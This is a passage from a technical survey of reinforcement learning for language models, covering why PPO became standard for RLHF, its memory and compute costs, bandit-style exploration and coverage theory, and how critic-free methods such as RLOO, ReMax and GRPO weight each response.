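The summaries were good enough to make the method worth copying. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised learning. But an experiment in the appendix suggests that PPO itself was not the reason. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, and the PPO model had moved further from the supervised model as measured by KL divergence. However, best-of-N has to generate N responses every time someone uses the model, whereas PPO's extra computation happens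 once, during training.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they followed Stiennon et al. in the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT. They kept PPO's clipping at 0.2 but made only one pass over each batch of 512 responses, in eight minibatches. PPO alone made the model worse at several standard language tasks, so they also tried adding next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining data to the updates. The models they call InstructGPT were trained this way.

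| | Discount factor | Passes over each batch | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the robot benchmark | 0.99 | 10 | separate small network |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 1 | 4 | shares a network with the policy |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1 | 4 | separate, same size as the policy |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | separate, 6 billion parameters |

Along this line the discount disappeared and the reuse of samples shrank, while the critic grew into a language model of its own.

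### Stated reasons and likely ones

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they used policy gradients because the reward model changes during training. This reason still applied to some of the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, who retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. It no longer applied once Stiennon and colleagues began collecting comparisons in large batches between runs, which left the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Even where it applied, it supported policy gradients in general, since a plain policy gradient without a critic or clipping would also have handled a changing reward model.

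The rest is inference, but the circumstances strongly suggest that OpenAI used PPO because it was a tested in-house algorithm, known for working without much tuning, and the team had little reason to look for another. All of this work came from OpenAI, with DeepMind as a partner in 2017. Alec Radford was an author of the PPO paper and of both papers that brought PPO to language models. John Schulman, the PPO paper's first author, was also an author of the InstructGPT paper, and both men helped write the Baselines library. *REBEL* later called it odd that language-model training had inherited PPO.

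Published code probably helped the recipe spread outside OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues released their training code for a small version of GPT-2, and Hugging Face's TRL, an early open-source library for RLHF, based the structure of its PPO implementation on their work. Someone who wanted to reproduce InstructGPT could therefore start from working PPO code, but would have had to write and debug their own code to use another algorithm.

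### The cost of four models

The full recipe uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. The first two are trained, while the other two are frozen. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for a model being trained, to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen one. If all four models have 6.7 billion parameters, the larger size in the summarisation experiments, the policy and the critic need roughly 107 GB each and the other two roughly 13 GB each. The total is about 240 GB, not counting memory for the text being processed, and the critic takes up about 45% of it.

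The memory saved by removing the critic depends heavily on its size relative to the policy. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a critic and a reward model of 6 billion each. By the same arithmetic, their critic took up about 3% of the memory. They had found that training a reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic, and that using a reward model and critic of that size would greatly increase the compute PPO needed.

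PPO requires extra computation as well as memory. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning stage took about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### The reputation of simpler methods

Researchers had trained language systems on whole-sequence rewards for years before this. Ziegler and colleagues list many such projects. The reward was usually an automatic metric, such as BLEU for translation or ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Dong and colleagues (2018) explicitly presented their summarisation system, BanditSum, as a contextual bandit. Researchers usually used some form of REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, and treated the whole text as one action. REINFORCE needs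 no clipping and can run without a critic.

These methods had a reputation for being noisy and hard to start. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2016) first trained their model on next-word prediction. They then applied REINFORCE to the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it to earlier words.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) were more pessimistic in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They argued that common methods took impractically long to converge and were likely to help only where the pretrained model was already close to the correct translation. They suggested that some of the reported gains came from a more sharply peaked output distribution and had little to do with the reward.

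The bad reputation was partly due to poor rewards, which a better optimiser would not have fixed. Ziegler and colleagues quote an earlier summarisation paper that found that optimising ROUGE alone could make summaries worse. In the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback.

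The noise was real, but it may not have required PPO. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues found that plain policy gradients used data poorly and lacked robustness, and PPO beat a tuned version of them on almost all of the robot tasks. But those were small networks learning to move without pretraining. The translation results came from models much weaker than GPT-3. A critic and clipping can't solve the problem that Choshen and colleagues describe, because neither helps if the policy almost never samples a good response. None of the three OpenAI papers on language models reports a comparison between PPO and REINFORCE, so PPO became standard before anyone had shown, on a large pretrained model, that its additional components were necessary.

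## What an enormous set of possible responses does to bandit algorithms

Even if RLHF is a contextual bandit, standard bandit algorithms can't replace PPO, because a language model has far too many arms. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 100 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses, or about 10⁴⁵⁰. RLHF still works because language models have structure that the textbook methods don't use, but that structure also restricts training to responses that the starting model already writes sometimes.

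### Algorithms that list the arms

A well-known family of bandit algorithms uses upper confidence bounds. For each arm, the learner takes the average reward and adds a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm gets more tries. It then plays the arm with the highest total. This works well for a website choosing among five headlines. A new headline has a wide margin, so the site shows it to visitors and stops showing it if enough of them ignore it. But the learner has to play every arm at least once, because all of them start out untried.

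The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster, up to logarithmic factors, than

√(K · |A| · log|F|),

where K is the number of rounds, |A| is the number of arms and |F| is the number of candidate loss functions that the learner considers. A nearly matching lower bound from earlier work means that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For five headlines and 10,000 visitors, the square root of K · |A| is about 224 lost clicks, or roughly one visitor in 45. For 10⁴⁵⁰ responses and a million rounds it is 10²²⁸, which is useless as a guarantee, since a learner that gets every round wrong loses only a million. The bound starts to mean something when there are more rounds than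 arms.

Levy and Mansour cite the success of policy optimisation in language models as one motivation, and their algorithm updates a policy gradually, much as RLHF does. It also gives each arm an exploration bonus. The bonus, capped at 1, is a constant divided by one plus the expected number of times past policies would have played the arm in this context. With a short list of arms, this steers the learner towards the neglected ones. With 10⁴⁵⁰ responses, practically all are neglected gibberish and keep the full bonus.

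Choosing a response is also a problem. Even a learner that could predict the reward of any response perfectly would still have to find the best one, and an algorithm that compares every response would take impractically long.

### Shared features and sampling

These bounds come from a worst case in which the reward of one arm reveals nothing about the others. Text responses rarely fit that case. For example, "The answer is 12" and "The answer is twelve" are separate arms, but you can guess the score of one from the score of the other. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, point out that merely duplicating some of the arms can make general-purpose algorithms for short lists of arms perform worse.

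Their remedy is to describe each arm by d numbers, called features, and to assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

f(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), g(x)⟩.

Here φ(x, a) is the known list of features, and g(x) is a list of weights that the learner must estimate for each context. In news recommendation, φ might come from a language model's representation of the article and g from what is known about the reader. If there were only three features and no noise, three well-chosen articles would determine a reader's weights, and the learner could then predict the reward of every other article. Zhu and colleagues use this idea for exploration. Their simpler algorithm usually plays the arm with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise picks from a small set of arms whose features together cover all directions in feature space. Their main algorithm has regret that grows with the square root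 of the number of rounds and depends on d, but not on the number of arms. In experiments with thousands to millions of arms, both algorithms typically beat existing methods.

This solves the learning problem, but the algorithms still have to choose an arm. To do so, they need a subroutine that returns the arm with the highest weighted sum of features, for any weights. Such subroutines exist for some very large sets. For example, if each arm is a way of pairing up the points of a network, Edmonds' algorithm finds the best pairing without listing them all. No comparable method is known for finding the text that a neural reward model would score highest. Such a method might not be desirable either, because the highest-scoring text is likely to be one of the strange responses that the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

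A language model can instead sample a response. To write 100 tokens, it computes 100 distributions over 32,000 tokens each, which takes 3.2 million probabilities rather than one for each of the 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses. The policy gradient update uses only the sampled responses, and the number of arms does not appear in it. The network's weights also serve as shared features, so an update that makes one good response more likely also raises the probability of similar responses, including some that the policy has never written. Sampling can't replace finding the best arm in general, but it suits the KL-regularised objective, whose solution is a distribution over responses rather than a single best one.

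### How concentrated the probability is

Sampling is useful only because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already ruled out most strings of tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) measured this effect in a Llama model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, fine-tuned on dialogues. After the first token of a response, the most likely token at each step had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had over 90%. The entropy of the distribution, a measure of its randomness, dropped sharply after the first token and stayed low. The paper concludes that the search space is far smaller in practice than it looks, which is part of its case against PPO.

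The measurement explains why samples are usually sensible, but there are still too many possible responses to list. Sixteen options at each of 100 positions allow about 10¹²⁰ responses. If the top token had a probability of exactly 0.6 at every position, the response made up entirely of top tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻²². A model that puts 90% of its probability on the top 16 tokens will also pick, on average, ten tokens out of 100 from outside that group. Training a policy on such a model will practically never repeat a long response, so the policy has to generalise between responses.

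Concentrating probability on fewer tokens also limits exploration. The less probability the model leaves for unusual tokens, the less often it writes unusual responses, and a good response that it rarely writes will rarely get a score.

### Rare successes and coverage

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction p of the policy's responses to a prompt. Then n independent samples contain at least one accepted response with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

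| Success probability p | At least one success in 16 samples | At least one success in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

At p = 0.001, all 16 rewards are 0 in more than 98% of groups, so the policy gradient is also zero. The policy learns nothing from the prompt until it samples a successful response, which is why Kreutzer and colleagues gave their translation model a warm start.

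Theorists describe how well a starting model is placed by its coverage. One common definition compares the reference policy with π*, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

C(π*) = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

If the best policy produces some response half of the time and the reference policy produces it once in a thousand, the coefficient is at least 500. A high coefficient means poor coverage. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the reference policy to get a good one.

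The coefficient can't exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With R_max = 1, this ceiling is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. A small β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, but the responses it would need to find can then be much rarer. When projects train on verifiers with β set to zero, the coefficient has no ceiling.

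### Exploring on purpose

Most RLHF algorithms sample from the current policy and have no mechanism for seeking out informative responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) calls this passive exploration and shows that it can fail with only two arms. The proof concerns online DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons between its own responses. It uses a reference policy that gives the better arm a very small probability. With constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces over up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds then falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. A textbook bandit algorithm would avoid this failure by trying both arms. The failure comes from the starting probabilities rather than the number of arms, and Xie and colleagues note that PPO has the same problem.

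Their own algorithm, XPO, follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty: act as if the most favourable view consistent with the data were true. Either the view is right and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the learner finds out. In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and obtains a comparison. It then minimises the usual DPO loss plus one extra term,

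α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ),

where the ỹᵢ are the responses drawn from the reference policy and α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of typical responses from the reference policy. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses become more likely, while the comparisons collected so far restrain the policy from moving to responses that are known to be bad. Unlike a bonus for each untried arm, this one requires no list of arms.

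The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on what Xie and colleagues call coverability. This is a ratio like coverage, but it compares the policies under consideration with the best possible sampling distribution rather than with the reference policy. In the two-arm example, a coin flip gives each arm a probability of one half, so coverability is at most 2, however badly the reference policy covers the better arm. For language models, coverability could in principle be as large as the number of responses. It is smaller if the policies have much in common, but nobody knows how small it is for a real model. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO that lack XPO's bonus while using significantly less preference data.

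The bonus also makes the loss function non-convex, even for simple policies, so gradient descent might get stuck. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this problem. They count the rewards the learner requests separately from the responses it samples. Passive exploration requests a reward for every response it samples, so the two numbers are equal, and in the worst case both grow with the coverage coefficient.

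Foster and colleagues prove that good exploration can remove the coverage coefficient from the number of rewards the learner must request, but not from the computation it needs. Their proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner can access responses only by sampling from the reference policy or another policy in the class. It could search for a policy that often produces the hidden response, but the number of policies it would have to try grows exponentially with the number of features. It could instead keep sampling until the response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. The only other option is to request rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses.

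They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit:

1. For each of many prompts, draw pairs of responses from the reference policy and compute how their features differ. Request rewards only when the difference is unlike those already collected.
2. Fit a reward function to the collected differences.
3. Draw more responses from the reference policy, and keep each one with a probability that rises with its fitted reward. Ignore the fitted reward wherever the collected data say too little about it.
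4. Score the response that was kept along with a fresh one from the reference policy, add both to the data, and return to step 2.

The first step plays the same role as the small set of representative arms in Zhu and colleagues' algorithms, but needs no subroutine for finding the best arm. The number of rewards depends on the number of features and the desired accuracy, but not on coverage. The number of sampled responses grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues also prove that algorithms like XPO, which explore only with the policies they train, cannot match this, because their running time can't be polynomial in general if they need few rewards.

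How much this saves depends on how much time or compute it takes to get a reward. If the score comes from a person or a slow proof checker, it could be worth sampling thousands of responses to find one to score. But a learned reward model can score a finished response in one pass, while writing that response takes a pass for every token. Sampling then takes more compute than scoring, and exploration can't remove that work. The results also assume that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if all but the last layer of the network were frozen. It is unknown whether they hold when the whole model is trained.

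Another approach tracks uncertainty by training several policies. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses Thompson sampling, an old bandit strategy in which the learner draws one plausible reward function at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Arms with uncertain rewards look best under some of the draws, so the learner sometimes tries them. *POETS* represents the beliefs with a set of policies, each trained on a differently weighted version of the same data, and a randomly chosen policy writes each response. The policies share nearly all their weights and differ only in small additions to the last layer, so 16 of them take 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. With a single policy, the method reduces to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

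In searches for proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits, POETS needed fewer evaluations than the alternatives Menet and colleagues tried, and it also improved training on mathematics and code. They prove a regret bound for exact Thompson sampling, which POETS approximates. The number of arms does not appear in the bound, which depends instead on how much T observations can reveal about the rewards. If the rewards of different responses were unrelated, every new response would be equally informative, and the bound would grow as fast as T and guarantee nothing. POETS therefore relies on related responses having related rewards, as the methods based on features do. All of its policies also start from the same pretrained model, so disagreement among them is unlikely to produce a response that the model would almost never write.

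### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how limited coverage affects the policy gradient. In the paper's model, each prompt has one correct response, a sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. The outcome reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. As in the work of Foster and colleagues, training changes only the weights on fixed features.

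Let α be the probability that the base model, the model before reinforcement learning, writes the correct response to a prompt. On prompts with a given α, a version of the policy gradient needs about 1/α + 1/ε reward queries to reduce the error to ε, leaving out logarithms and a factor for how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. If α is 1%, the task is easy, because 1/α is only 100. The number of queries needed to reduce the error over all prompts depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the value that α falls below on a fraction ε of prompts. If we want an error of 5%, and the base model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of writing the correct response on the worst 5% of prompts, training takes on the order of a million reward queries.

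In the worst case, the base model is no better than chance on those prompts, and the number of queries rises to about kᴺ. The paper calls this the base-model barrier and proves that, for some problems, no algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can avoid it. Better pretraining doesn't help much in the paper's model, because in the worst case, pretraining that is too short to reach error ε by itself also leaves the likelihood quantile at the level of random guessing.

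A process reward indicates after each token whether the response is still correct, so the learner can search for one token at a time. With k possible tokens at each of N positions, the search takes at most about Nk queries instead of kᴺ. For ten possible tokens and 20 positions, that is 200 queries instead of 10²⁰.

Foster and colleagues find a similar gain from exploring token by token, under the extra assumption that the best policy can also be written as a next-token model of the same simple kind. If the best policy gives each of 20 tokens twice the probability that the reference policy does, the ratio for the whole response is about a million, but the ratio for each token is only 2. To benefit from this advantage of the token-level description, a learner has to be able to return to a partial response and try different continuations, which is easy with text. It also needs some way to tell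 which partial responses are promising.

The barrier is a worst-case result, and real tasks are usually easier. A mathematics problem has a huge number of acceptable solutions, so the base model's chance of writing an acceptable one can be high even if each particular solution is very unlikely. The process reward in the theoretical model, however, is more favorable than real ones because it is never wrong. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a pattern similar to the barrier in practice when they compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on the Math500 benchmark. The post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles over most of the range, but on the hardest prompts the estimates for both models were zero.

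### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

These theories all predict that reinforcement learning works best on tasks the starting model can already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it can also teach the model tasks it could not do before. They often measure progress with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a large k stays about the same.

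*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that training with verifiers often improved results for small k without extending what the model could solve with a large k. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite other work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, where likely responses become even likelier, matched or beat reinforcement learning.

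Experiments with random rewards also suggest that training can amplify existing knowledge. Random rewards contain no information about the correct answers, yet earlier work found that they improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the model samples its most probable answers most often, so those answers also collect the most rewards by chance. If the training prompts are all mathematics and these answers are mostly right, the model's scores can rise. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the output more random and the model worse.

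Clay and colleagues also tested coverage directly by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 for the exact quotation and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for rambling. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5% and learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Other differences between the two models might explain this gap, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probability within the same model. It learned quickly after fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely, and failed completely after fine-tuning that suppressed it. The starting success rate needed for learning presumably depends on the number of samples. At 0.5%, a group of 16 responses contains a success about 8% of the time, so a longer or larger run might have worked.

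The failures disappeared when the reward was more informative. Clay and colleagues scored each response by its edit distance from the quotation, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. A near miss now earned more than a complete miss, so the policy could improve gradually and learn behaviour it had practically no chance of producing at the start. This reward still gives one score to a whole response, so the problem is still a contextual bandit. For a competition mathematics problem, they used a process reward model that gave partial credit for five intermediate results. The people who designed both rewards knew the solution, which is rarely possible for a task that nobody has solved yet.

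Abdulsalam and colleagues present the strongest case that a plain outcome reward can be enough. They trained a small model from scratch on chains of symbol rewriting so that they would know exactly what it had been trained on before reinforcement learning. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol, and it received a reward of 1 if the format and the final symbol were right. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

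| Difficulty | Starting model, pass@64 | Starting model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After training with GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. These combined steps were valid but had never appeared as single steps in pretraining, and they overtook the original rules after about 12,500 iterations. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another model by keeping only its successful responses and imitating them. It improved faster at first and then stalled. It also tried plenty of combined steps, but many of them were invalid. Successful responses can contain invalid steps, and a model trained to imitate those responses learns the invalid steps too. GRPO also makes steps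 less likely if they are more common in failed responses to the same prompt.

This is consistent with the theory of coverage. Each difficulty level had only 16 test problems, and zero successes in 1,024 attempts on each is compatible with an average success rate as high as one in 5,000. More importantly, 60% of the training problems came from level 1, where the starting model succeeded fairly often, and the rest came from levels 2 and 3. The policy could therefore earn rewards from the beginning, learn shortcuts on easier problems and use them on harder ones. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues has a single prompt, so it excludes this kind of transfer between problems. In practice, the starting model may not need to cover solutions to the hardest problems if it covers solutions to some easier problems that teach the same skills.

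To test whether the result was peculiar to an artificial language, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits. After training, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of the shortcuts also worked with new variables, and on one type of problem that training had never required. Training may only have made existing responses more frequent, since a language model can always assign some tiny probability to such a solution, but the increase makes a large difference to anyone with a limited number of samples.

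## Learning from one reward per response: REINFORCE and its baselines

REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs no critic, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Most later algorithms without a critic differ from it mainly in the number they multiply each response's gradient by. Some choices of this number only reduce noise, while others also change what the policy is trained to do.

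### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

For a single prompt x, the policy gradient is the average of R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, where R includes the KL penalty if there is one. One sampled response therefore gives an unbiased estimate, which means that it is right on average. Subtracting a baseline b from the score changes that average by

E[b · ∇log π(y | x)] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

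The proof moves b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b is the same for every response the policy might have sampled. So the baseline can depend on the prompt, the current policy, or other responses to the same prompt, but not on the sampled response. For example, a baseline equal to the response's own reward would make every weight zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

Any permitted baseline leaves the average alone, but some reduce noise much more than others. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, give the formula for the best one:

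b* = E[‖∇log π(y | x)‖² · R(x, y)] / E[‖∇log π(y | x)‖²].

The best baseline is an average of the rewards in which responses with longer gradients count for more. If all the gradients are about equally long, it is the expected reward. But their lengths can differ greatly when there are few possible responses. Suppose there are two, each with its own adjustable parameter, and the policy picks the right one 90% of the time, earning a reward of 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one. The wrong response's gradient is then nine times as long, and the best baseline is 0.1 rather than the expected reward of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 would be noisier than subtracting nothing. This probably matters less for long responses, because each one is so rare that no single response dominates. Li and colleagues think the exact formula requires too much computation, so practical methods estimate the expected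 reward instead.

### The weights compared

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that the popular algorithms share one update. For k responses to a prompt, it is

(1/k) · Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x),

leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. The methods differ in the weight wᵢ:

- REINFORCE without a baseline uses the reward Rᵢ.
- REINFORCE with a moving average subtracts the average of all rewards so far in training.
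- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other k − 1 responses to the same prompt.
- ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy response, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next token.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average reward of all k responses and divides by their standard deviation.
- REINFORCE++ also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but takes both over the whole training batch.
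- RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) gives the best of the k responses a weight of 1 and the others 0.

Suppose a verifier scores four responses 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three responses from each reward, so the right response gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right response then gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

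| Method | Weight of the right response | Weight of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Moving average of 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response right | 0 | −1 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++, half the batch right | 1 | −1 |
| RAFT | 1 | 0 |

GRPO's weights for this prompt are 1.73 times those of RLOO, so the two methods push the model in the same direction, as they do for any group of responses. GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition for a safe baseline, but the effect is trivial. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group mean always gives (k − 1)/k times the RLOO weight. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update is therefore (k − 1)/k times the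 true gradient, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

RAFT matches plain REINFORCE in this example, but not with scores from a reward model. If four responses score −3, −4, −5 and −6, RAFT imitates the first as strongly as if it had scored 3. It uses the other three only to rank the first above them. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat RAFT on every dataset and model they tried, and was less affected by noisy rewards.

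### How much noise the baselines remove

A baseline has to allow for differences between prompts. For example, a policy might train on two prompts, one that it gets right 90% of the time and one that it gets right 10%. If all gradients are about equally long, the average squared weight roughly measures the noise from one response.

| Baseline | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
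| Moving average of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| RLOO with four responses | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Greedy response, right on the easy prompt only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True expected reward | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The moving average reduces noise on the easy prompt but adds noise on the hard one, because it penalises the policy for failing where it usually fails. RLOO and ReMax come close to the ideal because they estimate how well the policy does on each prompt. ReMax's baseline, the reward of the greedy response, works well here because that response is right on the easy prompt. If it were wrong, the noise on that prompt would return to 0.90.

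RLOO and ReMax both have to generate extra responses. Ahmadian and colleagues describe this as the tradeoff for RLOO's better baseline. But RLOO also learns from every response it generates, while ReMax uses the greedy response only to compute its baseline.

Baselines matter more with a reward model than with a verifier. Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, but adding a constant to every score changes every weight in plain REINFORCE. If all scores lie between 10 and 11, each sampled response gets a large positive weight, and the policy has to learn from the small differences between these weights. All the baselines above remove the constant, although a moving average does so gradually.

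### What ReMax gains by dropping the critic

Li and colleagues designed ReMax around three properties of RLHF that PPO does not use. First, simulation is fast. A robot may take so long to finish an episode that it can be worth predicting the return instead of waiting for it, but a language model with under 10 billion parameters usually finishes a response and gets its score within three seconds. Second, the environment is deterministic, so the only randomness a critic could average over is the policy's own. Third, the reward comes only at the end of the response, so the old objection that REINFORCE ignores the information in intermediate rewards does not apply.

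Even with these properties, REINFORCE still needs a baseline. In a preliminary experiment with the language model OPT-1.3B, Li and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE failed to improve the reward and that its gradients were far larger than those of ReMax. ReMax differs only in subtracting the reward of the greedy response. This baseline is valid because it depends only on the prompt and the current policy, not on the sampled response. Li and colleagues prove that it reduces gradient noise when there are only two possible responses, each one token long, and the better one has a probability of at most one half. The proof effectively assumes positive rewards, since subtracting a greedy reward of 0 changes nothing. They conjecture that the result holds more generally.

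Removing the critic saves roughly 50% of memory according to the preprint, and 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model according to the published version (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024). On four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, PPO could train Llama2-7B only by moving some data to the computer's main memory, which slows training. ReMax could train without doing this. When both methods moved data, one pass through the training data took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 hours with ReMax. ReMax took 2.4 hours when it didn't move data. Both reached the same average reward, although ReMax's responses were longer (178 tokens compared with 132).

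ReMax is faster than PPO if generating a response takes less time than training a network on it, because in each iteration PPO generates one response per prompt and trains two networks, while ReMax generates two responses and trains one network. With the slower set-up, Li and colleagues measured about 5 seconds for PPO's generation and 53 seconds for its training steps, so the extra response added little time. For a reasoning model that writes many thousands of tokens per response, generation could easily take longer than training, and the time saving would shrink or disappear, though ReMax would still save memory.

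### Dividing by the standard deviation

In July 2026, Bay and Yearick called GRPO the workhorse of training with verifiers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, apparently to keep updates at a similar size. This is harmless within one prompt, as the comparison with RLOO shows. But the standard deviation differs between prompts, so the division changes how much each prompt counts.

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. RLOO's average update is the gradient of p. With a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is ∇p divided by that. Davis and Recht show that this is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). They also consider rejection sampling, which keeps only the correct responses and averages their gradients. Its update approaches ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. The methods therefore maximise different functions of the same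 success probability:

| Success probability | Weight on ∇p, RLOO | Weight on ∇p, GRPO | Weight on ∇p, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives equal extra weight to prompts that the policy almost never solves and prompts that it almost always solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), omits the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it trains for the plain success rate, as RLOO does.

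The figures in the table are for very large groups. Bay and Yearick work out what happens in a group of realistic size. If the verifier accepts some of the responses and rejects the others, GRPO's update is exactly

σ · (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. For eight responses, σ is 0.50 if four are right and 0.33 if one is right. With the same difference between the average gradients, the evenly split group moves the policy 1.5 times as far under GRPO and 2.3 times as far under Dr. GRPO. GRPO thus still learns most from prompts of medium difficulty, only less so. Small groups also weaken its emphasis on hard prompts. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight achieves only 54% of the average update that the large-group formula predicts, and it would take 69 responses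 to reach 95%.

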